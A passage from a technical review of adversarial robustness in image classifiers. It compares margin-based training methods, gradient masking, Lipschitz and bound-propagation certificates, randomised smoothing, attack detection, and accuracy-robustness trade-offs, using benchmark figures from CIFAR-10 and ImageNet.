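Elsayed and colleagues also applied their penalty to hidden layers, where it increases the distance between an image's features and the decision boundary. Other methods rely mainly on keeping the features of different classes far apart. RobustBench includes one such network, from *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), which correctly classifies 89.16% of unaltered test images but only 0.28% under AutoAttack. For a network trained with ClusTR, a method based on clustering, the corresponding figures are 91.03% and 0.00%.

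Like logits, distances between features have no fixed scale. Suppose an image's features lie at a distance of 10 from the boundary in feature space, and an attacker can cover that distance with a change of length 0.1 to the image. Training might increase the distance to 100 by making the early layers ten times as steep, but a change of length 0.1 to the image would still be enough to reach the boundary.

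### Comparing the methods on equal terms

The RobustBench scores suggest that GAIRAT and DyART are far better than the original adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, and that MMA is slightly worse. But these networks differ in size, training data and training recipe. Xu and colleagues removed most of these differences by training every method without extra data on the same architecture, WideResNet-28-10 (28 layers deep, with layers 10 times wider than in a basic version). The table shows the RobustBench scores as of April 2026 next to those of Xu and colleagues. All are robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255, except that GAIRAT's RobustBench network was designed for 0.031.

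| Method | Network on RobustBench | Extra training images | RobustBench | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 44.04% | 53.20% |
| MMA | WideResNet-28-4 | none | 41.44% | 44.02% |
| GAIRAT | WideResNet-28-10 | yes | 59.64% | 38.16% |
| DyART | WideResNet-28-10 | 10 million synthetic | 63.89% | 54.69% |
| Hidden-space separation | ResNet-110 | none | 0.28% | not tested |

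In the like-for-like comparison, adversarial training scores nine points higher than the old leaderboard entry of Mądry and colleagues, which is 44.04%. Both use the same idea, but the newer recipe includes averaging the weights during training and stopping before the network overfits. Anyone who compares a recent method with the old entry also credits that method with these improvements.

Network size explains little of MMA's low score. WideResNet-28-10 has about six times as many weights as MMA's RobustBench network, but using it raised MMA's score by less than three points and left it nine points behind adversarial training. MMA also lost its advantage against larger changes, scoring 13.8% at 16/255 while adversarial training scored 16.1%. Xu and colleagues chose each method's settings for the best result at 8/255, which may have put MMA at a disadvantage against changes of other sizes.

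GAIRAT ranked last in this comparison, 15 points behind adversarial training. Its high score on RobustBench is due to extra training images labeled by a network. Carmon and colleagues, who introduced these images, used them to train a network with the same architecture but without GAIRAT's weighting. RobustBench lists that network at 59.53%, 0.1 points below GAIRAT. A method that weights images by logit margin also did worse than its unweighted counterpart, TRADES, scoring 50.14% against 54.28%.

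DyART did best at 8/255, but it beat adversarial training by only 1.5 points and TRADES by 0.4, and TRADES did better at 12/255 and 16/255. The synthetic images added 9.2 points, about six times the gain from replacing adversarial training with DyART. Adversarial training also benefits from such images. Another WideResNet-28-10 on RobustBench reached 67.31% with 20 million synthetic images, 3.4 points more than DyART reached with half as many, though its clean accuracy was slightly lower (92.44% against 93.69%).

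Xu and colleagues ran these experiments themselves, so the settings may favour their method, DyART. That would make its small lead less certain. Favourable settings are less likely to explain the failure of GAIRAT, which Hitaj and colleagues had already found to be weak.

### A margin that only one attack respects

Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, tested which components of DyART make it robust by adding parts of it to the first-order loss of Elsayed and colleagues. They trained all their networks on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and held back 5,000 for choosing settings. Every network used VGG-16, a convolutional architecture smaller than the WideResNets above. To keep the comparison simple, they left out hidden-layer margins, weight averaging and synthetic images, and computed the first-order estimate only for the strongest rival class.

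They tested the networks at 8/255 with APGD-CE, which is APGD with the cross-entropy loss, and with the full AutoAttack, which includes APGD-CE. For each method, the table shows the network with the best result under APGD-CE. "Burn-in" is a period of ordinary training before the margin loss begins.

| Training | Clean | APGD-CE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 89.24% | 0% | 0% |
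| First-order loss | 87.35% | 14.29% | 0% |
| with burn-in | 86.44% | 27.64% | 0% |
| with burn-in and exponential cost, λ = 25 | 85.15% | 26.78% | 0% |
| with burn-in and exponential cost, λ = 1000 | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |
| with margins from FAB | 85.24% | 5.40% | 0% |
| with margins from FAB and the soft boundary | 85.26% | 25.70% | 0% |
| DyART | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |

Someone who used only APGD-CE would conclude that the best first-order network is much more robust than DyART and more accurate on unaltered images. Under AutoAttack, that network loses almost all of its robustness, because the other three attacks found a boundary within 8/255 of nearly all the images that had withstood APGD-CE. For DyART, they found errors on only another 0.28% of test images. Different search methods therefore gave nearly the same result for DyART, although this doesn't prove that its margins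 exceed 8/255.

The first-order networks show the typical signs of gradient masking, and their loss could have caused it by pushing the logits up until the cross-entropy gradient vanished. Raising λ from 25 to 1000 makes this push 40 times as strong, and the apparent robustness jumped with the same change. Rescaling the logits and running APGD-CE again would test this explanation.

Brooks and colleagues may have made the problem worse by how they selected networks. They chose the settings with the highest validation accuracy under APGD-CE, which favours networks on which this attack fails for any reason. Selecting by AutoAttack would have taken more computation but would not have favoured networks that mask the cross-entropy gradient.

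### Do exact margin gradients explain DyART's result?

Brooks and colleagues conclude that burn-in helps, as does penalising small margins more heavily with an exponential cost. They also conclude that more accurate margin estimates do not necessarily help, but that an accurate gradient of the margin greatly improves robustness. The evidence for burn-in and the exponential cost is accuracy under APGD-CE, because AutoAttack accuracy stayed at or near zero whenever they added these components to the first-order loss. The two components may therefore have increased masking instead of margins.

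A further problem with the second conclusion is that the large gain probably came from a larger λ rather than from the exponential cost. At λ = 25, the exponential cost did slightly worse than the linear penalty it replaced. The large gain appeared only at λ = 1000, and the table has no run with the linear penalty at that λ. With the α that Xu and colleagues used, the two penalties also push on small margins almost equally hard.

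Their fourth conclusion is more plausible, but they say only that they "suspect" the gradients are responsible. Two of their networks are close to DyART, but both differ from it in more than the gradient. The first-order network with λ = 1000 shares DyART's burn-in, exponential cost and λ, but not its search for boundary points or its gradient. The network with FAB and the soft boundary has a similar search, but uses a different penalty and a λ of 25. To isolate the gradient's effect, they would have needed to train DyART with the divisor in its gradient held constant and everything else unchanged.

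An exact gradient is also hard to separate from an exact margin estimate, because the gradient formula has to be evaluated at the nearest boundary point. A poor search for that point gives a wrong gradient even if the formula is right. An accurate margin could well be useless without an accurate gradient, which would explain why FAB alone did not help, but accurate margins would still matter.

The same study also shows that the exact gradient alone is not enough. Brooks and colleagues report that the DyART network with the highest clean accuracy classified 84.89% of unaltered test images correctly. Its accuracy was 18.77% under APGD-CE but only 0.01% under AutoAttack. This network came from the same method with different settings, so DyART can also produce apparent robustness that a stronger attack removes.

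The exact gradient is not necessary either. MMA holds the divisor constant and still had 44.02% robust accuracy under AutoAttack in tests by Xu and colleagues. Standard adversarial training computes no margins and reached 53.20%. Like DyART, and unlike the first-order loss, both methods update the weights using the network's output at altered images, which an attack has moved to the boundary or beyond it. An update at the original image can reduce the loss without moving the boundary. This is harder at a point where the network is undecided or wrong, provided the attack used in training keeps finding such points.

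A network can gain some real robustness without training on altered images. *Robustness via Curvature Regularization, and Vice Versa* (2019), by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, penalises the curvature that makes a first-order estimate fail away from the image. A ResNet-18 from the paper has a robust accuracy of 38.50% on RobustBench.

The VGG-16 experiments do not show whether DyART's added complexity is worthwhile in a small network. DyART's clean accuracy was 16 points lower than that of ordinary training, and Brooks and colleagues did not compare it with standard adversarial training. In Xu and colleagues' larger networks, DyART and adversarial training had almost the same clean accuracy, 85.55% and 85.65%.

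## Can a minimum margin be proved?

Different attacks gave very similar estimates of DyART's robust accuracy, but proving a minimum margin requires a certificate. The minimum margin it proves for an image is called the image's certified radius. Certified accuracy at ε is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and whose certified radius is at least ε. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

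Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a certified decision is stable but not necessarily correct. A network that confidently mistakes a truck for a ship can have a large certified radius around that image, so certified accuracy counts only correctly classified images.

### Networks with a built-in slope limit

The Lipschitz guarantee is an image's logit margin divided by √2·L, where L is an upper limit on how fast the logits can change. For an ordinary network, nobody knows the smallest valid L. *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (2026) shows that computing it exactly is intractable even for a very simple family of networks. The product of the layer constants is also a valid L, but it is usually far too large. Researchers therefore design networks in which L cannot exceed 1.

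A network is 1-Lipschitz if each of its layers is. The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is the largest factor by which its weight matrix stretches any vector. Most designs use orthogonal or nearly orthogonal matrices. An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector, so the product of the layer constants bounds the network's constant much more tightly than in an ordinary network.

Ordinary gradient steps don't keep a matrix W orthogonal. One remedy adds a penalty on the difference between WᵀW and the identity matrix, but this only brings W close to orthogonal. Another remedy computes W from unrestricted parameters θ by a formula such as exp(θ − θᵀ), which always gives an orthogonal matrix but adds computation to every training step.

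*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) instead updates each matrix by multiplying it by a rotation small enough that a few terms of a power series approximate it well. Once per epoch, the algorithm replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. LipNeXt also avoids convolutions, the usual way of combining neighbouring pixels. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution on one channel, with the image wrapping round at its edges, preserves all distances only if it does nothing but shift the image and possibly reverse its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one position and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Its activation function takes the absolute value of some channels, which preserves their size, whereas a ReLU discards negative values. These choices allowed the researchers to train networks with up to two billion weights.

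A 1-Lipschitz network can still have tiny certified radii if its logit margins are tiny. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama addressed this in 2018 with a loss that takes the Lipschitz constant into account. In the form Brau and colleagues describe, training subtracts an offset, typically √2·L·ε, from the correct class's logit before computing the cross-entropy. The correct class then has the highest logit only if its original margin exceeds √2·L·ε, which is exactly when the certified radius exceeds ε. With L = 1 and ε = 0.5, the offset is about 0.71.

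The first-order margin loss of Elsayed and colleagues let a network raise its logit margins by scaling up its logits. A 1-Lipschitz network can't do this, since scaling would push its Lipschitz constant above 1. Brau and colleagues illustrate the difference with a CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 gives it a logit margin of 10.2, but the decision boundary is only about 0.07 away in ℓ2. A 1-Lipschitz network certifies a radius of about 0.24 with a logit margin of 0.34.

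### When a certificate is wrong

These guarantees also depend on the program that computes them. The power method, the standard way to find a matrix's largest stretching factor, approaches the true value from below. If the program stops early, L is too small and the certified radius is too large. Brau and colleagues cite work by Tobler and colleagues, who found exploitable errors in the code for GloRo, an earlier Lipschitz method. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, although too many images had adversarial examples within that radius for this figure to be correct.

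The proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports false certificates from a certifier whose code was formally verified and which computed in exact arithmetic, because the networks it certified still rounded when they ran. An adversary who controls the weights can exploit this to obtain false certificates for ordinary test images at standard budgets. To prevent this, Murray bounds the rounding error over the whole region and includes that bound in the certificate.

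### Carrying bounds through the layers

Bound propagation requires no limit on L. It starts with the range of values that an attacker can give each pixel and computes the range of every unit, layer by layer. If the correct logit stays above every other logit throughout the final ranges, the decision cannot change. The method is well suited to ℓ∞ budgets because they already set an interval for each pixel.

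For a linear unit whose inputs can each move by up to ε, the output can move by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are 0.5 and 0.3 and can each move by up to 0.1. Unit A computes 2x₁ − x₂, so its output is 0.7 ± 0.3, or 0.4 to 1.0. Unit B computes x₁ − x₂, so its output ranges from 0 to 0.4. Neither output can be negative, so a ReLU leaves both unchanged.

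Suppose the gap between the correct class and its rival is A − B, which equals x₁ and so never falls below 0.4. Subtracting the intervals gives a lower bound of only 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, which doesn't rule out a tie. This bound is too low because it combines the lowest A with the highest B, and no single input produces both. Over many layers, such errors can make the final ranges too wide to be useful.

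Linear bounds reduce this error by bounding each unit with linear functions of the network's input instead of two fixed numbers. In the example, x₂ cancels and the bound is exact. The bounds become approximate when a ReLU's input can be either negative or positive. If its input z ranges from −1 to 3, its output is at most 3(z + 1)/4, the straight line joining the ReLU's outputs at −1 and 3.

CROWN-IBP combines the two techniques by computing intervals for the hidden layers and then tracing linear bounds back from the output. It trains the network on the resulting worst-case logits. This method produced the small network on RobustBench and evidently made the bounds tight for it, since its certified accuracy at 8/255 in ℓ∞, 32.24%, almost equals its accuracy under AutoAttack.

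### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing, as introduced by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter in 2019, works with any classifier because it needs only the classifier's decisions. It adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, classifies many noisy copies of the image, and returns the most common class. The certificate applies to this vote, not to the network's decision on the original image.

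Suppose a share p of all possible noisy copies receive the winning class. The runner-up then has at most 1 − p, and the vote has an ℓ2 certified radius of

σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a share p of a normal distribution lies.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and an attacker who moves the image by r moves the whole cloud by r. The formula comes from the worst case, in which the network's boundary is flat and perpendicular to this movement, so the winning class loses votes fastest. A flat boundary with a share p of the cloud on the winning side lies σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from the centre, so the attacker must move the cloud that far before the winning class falls to half of the votes. Cohen and colleagues proved that no other boundary with the same p lets the attacker succeed with a smaller move. Brau and colleagues explain that smoothing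 is itself a kind of Lipschitz guarantee, because Φ⁻¹(p) can change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, whatever the underlying network.

With σ = 0.5, a share of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64, and a share of 0.99 gives 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16. Cutting the votes for other classes from 10% to 1% therefore less than doubles the radius.

In practice nobody knows p exactly, so the certificate uses a lower bound estimated from a sample. If all N sampled copies agree, the lower bound at 99.9% confidence is the value of p that satisfies

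p^N = 0.001.

For N = 100,000, p is 0.99993 and Φ⁻¹(p) is 3.81. At σ = 0.5, the certified radius therefore can't exceed 1.91, even if the network would assign the same class to every possible noisy copy. Doubling this limit without changing σ would take more than 500 trillion samples.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports experiments with 10,000 samples per image. At σ = 0.25, this number of samples limits the certified radius to 0.80, so the smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier's certified accuracy was 35.30% at a radius of 0.75 and zero at 1.0. Certifying one image took about 14 seconds on a single graphics processor, whereas a Lipschitz network needs only one run. At the confidence level used, the proof for each image also has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

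More noise raises the cap but makes the images harder to recognise. Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images fell from 86.61% at σ = 0.25 to 73.49% at 0.5 and 47.98% at 1.0, even though a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, cleaned each copy before classification. According to *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), methods without such a denoiser lose certified accuracy faster as the radius grows. However, a 2019 method that trains the network on adversarial examples for the smoothed classifier did best on CIFAR-10 at radii below 0.5.

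Sun and colleagues tried to avoid the trade-off by using a second smoothed network to choose σ separately for each image. The final radius is the smaller of the radius within which the choice of σ is certain not to change and the radius within which the vote is certain not to change. On ImageNet, at a radius of 1.0, this method had a certified accuracy of 48.0%, against 41.0% for the previous method that adapts σ to the image. But a fixed σ of 0.5 reached 52.4%, and it was also ahead at radii of 0.5 and 1.5. The adaptive method helps mainly when one classifier has to cover both small and large radii.

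### Current certified accuracies

The table compares LipNeXt with the smoothed classifiers that Sun and colleagues tested at a fixed σ. All radii are in ℓ2. The CIFAR-10 network from LipNeXt was trained with synthetic images, but the two ImageNet networks, each trained for a different radius, were not.

| Dataset | Radius | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 (0.14) | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 81.7% |
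| CIFAR-10 | 72/255 (0.28) | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 (0.42) | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | Smoothing, σ = 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | Smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 73.5% | 28.6% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 (0.14) | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | LipNeXt | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | Smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 52.4% |

On CIFAR-10, smoothing certifies slightly more images at a radius of 0.5 than LipNeXt does at 0.42, but it classifies fewer unaltered images correctly. On ImageNet, smoothing's certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 is 30 points higher than LipNeXt's, and the difference in clean accuracy is similar, at 33 points. Smoothing can use a large pretrained classifier without restricting its weights, while every layer of LipNeXt has to remain 1-Lipschitz.

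### Why attacks leave higher figures than proofs

When each pixel value can change by up to 8/255 (the ℓ∞ limit), the top network on RobustBench correctly classifies 73.71% of CIFAR-10 test images under AutoAttack, 41 percentage points more than CROWN-IBP can prove for its own network. Converting ℓ2 certificates does not close this gap. An ℓ2 certificate would need a radius of 1.74 to cover a change of 8/255 to every pixel value, and the adaptive smoothing of Sun and colleagues has a certified accuracy of only 8.83% at 1.75.

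Some of the 73.71% may be vulnerable to attacks that nobody has tried yet. But most of the gap between the two networks is already present on unaltered images, where the certified network's accuracy is 44.73% and the leading network's is 93.68%. The certified network loses 12 points between clean and certified accuracy, while the leading network loses 20 under attack. Training a network to have tight bounds probably rules out many useful ways of combining features, such as the cancellation between units A and B.

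The comparison also exaggerates how much accuracy is lost by requiring a proof. CROWN-IBP's network dates from 2020, has five layers and was trained without extra data. The leading network is far larger and was trained with 300 million synthetic images. Such images also help certified networks. For a LipNeXt network with 256 million weights, they raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.2% to 79.2% at a radius of 36/255, and from 43.3% to 54.9% at 108/255.

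The constraint on a Lipschitz network need not make its certified radii small. For any boundary between two classes, the distance to the boundary, counted as positive on one side and negative on the other, is a 1-Lipschitz function whose certificate equals the exact margin. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that 1-Lipschitz residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input, can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded region. The proof does not cover more than two classes or show that training finds the right function. In a trained network, the scores often change more slowly than the constraint permits, and the certificate then underestimates the margin.

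Smoothing certificates are loose for a different reason. They are calculated only from the share of votes, so they must hold for the worst boundary consistent with that share. The real boundary may be much farther from the input.

### Refusing inputs instead of certifying them

A Lipschitz bound can also help a system to detect attacks, as Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, showed in October 2026. Suppose a network labels an image "cat", and an attacker's change of ℓ2 length ε turns the label into "dog". The cat logit led the dog logit by at least the original image's logit margin, and it now trails by at least the altered image's logit margin. (Both margins are measured from the class that the network chose.) The gap between the two logits can change by at most √2·L·ε, so

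logit margin of altered image ≤ √2·L·ε − logit margin of original image.

The system doesn't have the original image, but that image's logit margin can't be negative. A successful adversarial example within the budget therefore has a logit margin of at most √2·L·ε. If the system rejects every input whose margin is at or below this threshold, it catches all such examples, however the attacker made them.

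With this threshold, the detector also refuses many unaltered images. On CIFAR-10 with SortNet, a 1-Lipschitz network, it refused 10.5% of them at ε = 0.1 and 58.5% at ε = 0.5. An earlier kind of detector, which refuses inputs whose certified radius is below ε, refused 86% at ε = 0.5, and Zhang and colleagues present their lower rate as an improvement. But dividing their threshold by √2·L gives the same rule, so the improvement must come from how the two detectors compute the radius, not from the new inequality.

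An attacker can also make the system refuse an image. An image needs a certified radius of more than 2ε to guarantee that the system still accepts it after a change of length ε.

Ordinary pretrained networks have no useful bound on L, so Zhang and colleagues estimate a local value. The detector attacks the input it has received and measures how fast the logit margin falls. A second version first moves the input to a nearby point with a larger logit margin and measures the fall from there. The guarantee then covers an adversarial example only if the estimate is at least as large as a value that depends on the original image. Researchers can check this in an experiment because they have the original, but a defender doesn't have it and so cannot tell which inputs the guarantee covers.

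With a standard CIFAR-10 network and ε = 0.1, the second version detected every adversarial example in the main test. The guarantee covered 75.0% of them, and the detector rejected 29.9% of unaltered images. At ε = 0.5, it rejected 93.6% of unaltered images. Adversarial training, which increases the logit margins of unaltered images relative to their local slopes, reduced this to 32.2%. In ℓ∞, the detector rejected 90.5% of unaltered images at ε = 2/255, a quarter of the usual budget.

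Zhang and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack that maximizes the wrong class's lead. At ε = 0.1 on CIFAR-10, the detector still caught every example, but the guarantee covered only 8.5% of them. Taking the largest of several local estimates raised the coverage to 77.5%, but the detector then refused about two percentage points more unaltered images. The attack did not try to make the local estimate too low. An attacker might do so by looking for misclassified points where the gradient is misleading, the same weakness that Goodfellow identified in CLEVER.

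## What limits how large the margins can become?

For about one in five CIFAR-10 test images, even the leading network on RobustBench gives the correct class but has a margin smaller than the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Larger margins might be impossible if some images of different classes are nearly identical. Accurate classification might also require a boundary close to the images, or networks might need more weights and more training images than they have had. For some photographs the budget may be too large, because a change of that size can turn them into pictures of something else.

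### How far apart the classes are

If two images of different classes are 2r apart, a classifier that labels both correctly must give at least one of them a margin of r or less, because its boundary crosses the straight line between them. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) tested whether this limit explains the low robust accuracy of image classifiers. They searched four datasets, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of the ImageNet classes), for the closest images with different labels, measuring distance in ℓ∞.

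| Dataset | Closest test and training image | Closest two training images | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

These figures leave out a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. On CIFAR-10, half the smallest distance is 0.106, or 27/255, more than three times the usual budget. Even on SVHN it is 0.047, or 12/255.

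Yang and colleagues proved that a robust classifier exists if the classes are separated by some minimum distance. Suppose any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart, and a classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. If an image changes by less than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class, so the classifier's decision stays the same.

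The measurements show that overlap between the images in these datasets doesn't explain the low robust accuracy at the usual budgets. But the classifier in the proof needs the distance to every image that could belong to a class, and no dataset contains all of those images. Separation in ℓ∞ is also easy, since two images are at least 0.212 apart if any one of their 3,072 values differs by that much. If we shuffled the CIFAR-10 labels at random, the classes would still be well separated, except for any near-duplicates. A classifier with large margins on those images would still exist, but it would be useless on new ones.

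The distance between classes is therefore only a rough guide to how robust a network can become. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) reports that robust accuracy tends to be higher when classes are farther apart, but also gives counterexamples. In one, networks were less robust on smoothed MNIST digits than on the originals, although the distances between classes were the same.

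Adversarial training produces boundaries far from most of the training images. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 93.5% on training images under ten-step PGD with a perturbation limit of 0.031, but only 43.5% on test images. Clean accuracy fell much less, from 99.8% to 83.5%. The network had enough capacity for large margins on the training images, so the main difficulty in this case was generalising them to test images.

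*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reaches the same conclusion and emphasises the amount of training data. Methods that usually improve generalisation only sometimes help. Yang and colleagues tried dropout, which switches off random units during training. It raised the robust accuracy of one network trained with TRADES from 48.6% to 52.3%, but slightly lowered the adversarially trained network's.

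### When accuracy requires small margins

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed data for which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The first feature of each input equals the correct class, +1 or −1, 95% of the time and the opposite class otherwise. The other d features work like the weak pixel values in the earlier example of non-robust features. Each averages η times the class, plus random noise with standard deviation 1. If η is 3/√d, a classifier that uses the average of these d features is more than 99% accurate. But an attacker who may change every feature by 2η can reverse that average and reduce accuracy to less than 1%.

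A classifier that uses only the first feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack, as long as the budget is below 1. No other combination of features can improve both accuracies. When an input's first feature is right, the attack makes its other features look like those of the opposite class. The altered input is then indistinguishable from an unaltered input of the opposite class whose first feature is wrong. The classifier has to treat both inputs alike, so it can classify only one of them correctly.

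Such unaltered inputs make up 5% of the data. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can misclassify at most a fifth of them, so it can be right about at most a fifth of the attacked inputs they resemble. Those attacked inputs make up 95% of the data, which limits robust accuracy to 19%. In general, if the first feature is right with probability p and the classifier's clean error is e,

robust accuracy ≤ p·e / (1 − p).

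With a clean accuracy of 96%, the limit is 76%. More training data can't raise it, because the conflict lies in the distribution itself.

Yang and colleagues object that these classes overlap, since the first feature is sometimes wrong and the noise has no upper limit, whereas the classes in image datasets are separated. But a sample from this distribution would easily pass their separation test. With d = 3,072, the attacker's budget is 0.108, and the closest two points of opposite classes in a sample of 50,000 would typically be about 3.8 apart, or 35 times the budget. Passing the test therefore doesn't show whether real photographs come from a distribution like this one. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not establish perfect robustness on the underlying distribution.

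The example of Tsipras and colleagues also does not prove that accuracy and robustness conflict for photographs. They grant that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier may exist for a given benchmark. Even then, a network that relies on non-robust features would lose accuracy when adversarial training prevents it from using them.

### Choosing between accuracy and robustness

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separate the two goals with an exact formula:

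robust error = natural error + boundary error.

The robust error is the share of inputs that the network misclassifies under at least one perturbation within the budget ε. It is the sum of the natural error, which is the share the network misclassifies without any attack, and the boundary error, which is the share it classifies correctly with a margin of at most ε. The leading RobustBench network has a measured robust error of 26.3%, with a natural error of 6.3% and a boundary error of 20.0%.

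Reducing one part can increase the other. In an example from the same paper, inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the correct class switches every ε. The most accurate classifier makes no errors on unaltered inputs, but an attacker can make it misclassify all of them. A classifier that always predicts the same class is wrong half the time, whether or not anyone attacks it.

TRADES, the training method that Zhang and colleagues derived from this formula, minimises

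L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max L(f(x), f(x′)) over all x′ within ε of x.

The first term is the ordinary loss for the label y. The second compares the network's output at the original image with its output at a nearby point, chosen to make the two differ as much as possible. This pushes the boundary away from the image even if the network misclassifies it. Because the second term doesn't use the label, it also works with unlabeled images. It has weight 1/λ. The table shows how this weight affected ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy measured under 20-step PGD at 0.031.

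| 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy by 18 points and lowered clean accuracy by about four. Raising it further to 5 increased robust accuracy by only six more points and lowered clean accuracy by another five. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.25 points, so the loss of clean accuracy depends heavily on the task.

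These results apply to one architecture and one training set. On RobustBench, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues has a clean accuracy of 87.14% and a robust accuracy of 44.04%, and the current leader far exceeds both. The trade-off that Zhang and colleagues measured is therefore not a fixed limit for CIFAR-10.

### Margins larger than they need to be

Some of the lost accuracy may come from margins that grow larger than the perturbation budget requires. In 2021, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli reported in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off* that adversarial training enlarges the margin excessively along certain adversarial directions and that this reduces accuracy. With a budget of 8/255, a margin of 20/255 adds no more to robust accuracy than a margin of 9/255, but it forces the network to give the same label to a larger region.

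Their remedy, Helper-based Adversarial Training (HAT), adds deliberately mislabeled examples. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) describes the method as TRADES with an additional term. If PGD changes the image x to x′, the helper example is

x + 2(x′ − x),

which lies twice as far from x in the same direction. HAT gives it a label that is wrong for x, with the help of an ordinarily trained network. The usual TRADES terms push the boundary beyond x′, and the helper example discourages it from moving past twice that distance.

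HAT's best network on RobustBench has 91.47% clean accuracy and 62.83% robust accuracy. It was trained on extra data, so a fair comparison needs a network with similar advantages. RobustBench also lists networks from *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) that have the same architectures as two of the HAT networks and were also trained on a million synthetic images.

| Architecture | HAT, clean | HAT, robust | Other method, clean | Other method, robust |
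|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 86.86% | 57.09% | 83.53% | 56.66% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 88.16% | 60.97% | 87.33% | 60.73% |

HAT's clean accuracy is 3.3 points higher for the small network and 0.8 points higher for the large one, with nearly equal robust accuracy. Other training details may differ, but these results support the claim that part of the loss of accuracy is avoidable. HAT probably makes the network less robust at larger perturbation budgets, since it trains the network to give a different answer at twice the usual distance. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) makes the same diagnosis and uses a second network as a teacher to keep the margins moderate.

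In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and identified the correctly classified training images with the smallest margins, which an attack could cause to be misclassified with a change of less than 0.8/255, a tenth of the perturbation budget. They then varied how strongly training perturbed these images. Reducing the perturbation to 0.8/255, or to zero, had almost no effect on the network's final robustness, and an appropriate reduction improved clean accuracy. Reducing the perturbation for all the other images instead lowered robustness sharply.

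This result conflicts with GAIRAT's approach of giving the most weight to images near the boundary. One possible reason is that these images have margins so far below 8/255 that training rarely raises them to that size, and trying to do so distorts the boundary elsewhere. Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to a mismatch between distances in the image and distances in the network's hidden layers, but the experiment does not test that explanation directly.

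### How many weights a smooth network needs

A network may have too few weights to represent a classifier with large margins, even if such a classifier exists. Bubeck and Sellke proved a "law of robustness" about this in 2021, which *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) restates and extends. Suppose a function with p parameters fits n training examples, each with d values, so closely that it also fits the random noise in their labels. Under this law, p must be at least on the order of n × d for the function's Lipschitz constant to stay bounded as the problem grows. Fitting the examples without bounding the Lipschitz constant takes far fewer parameters.

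The proof assumes isoperimetry, which means that any slowly changing function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. High-dimensional Gaussian noise has this property. Under this assumption, any given slowly changing function is extremely unlikely to match the random part of n labels. Only a huge collection of such functions is likely to contain one that matches, and a network's number of parameters limits how many sufficiently different functions it can compute.

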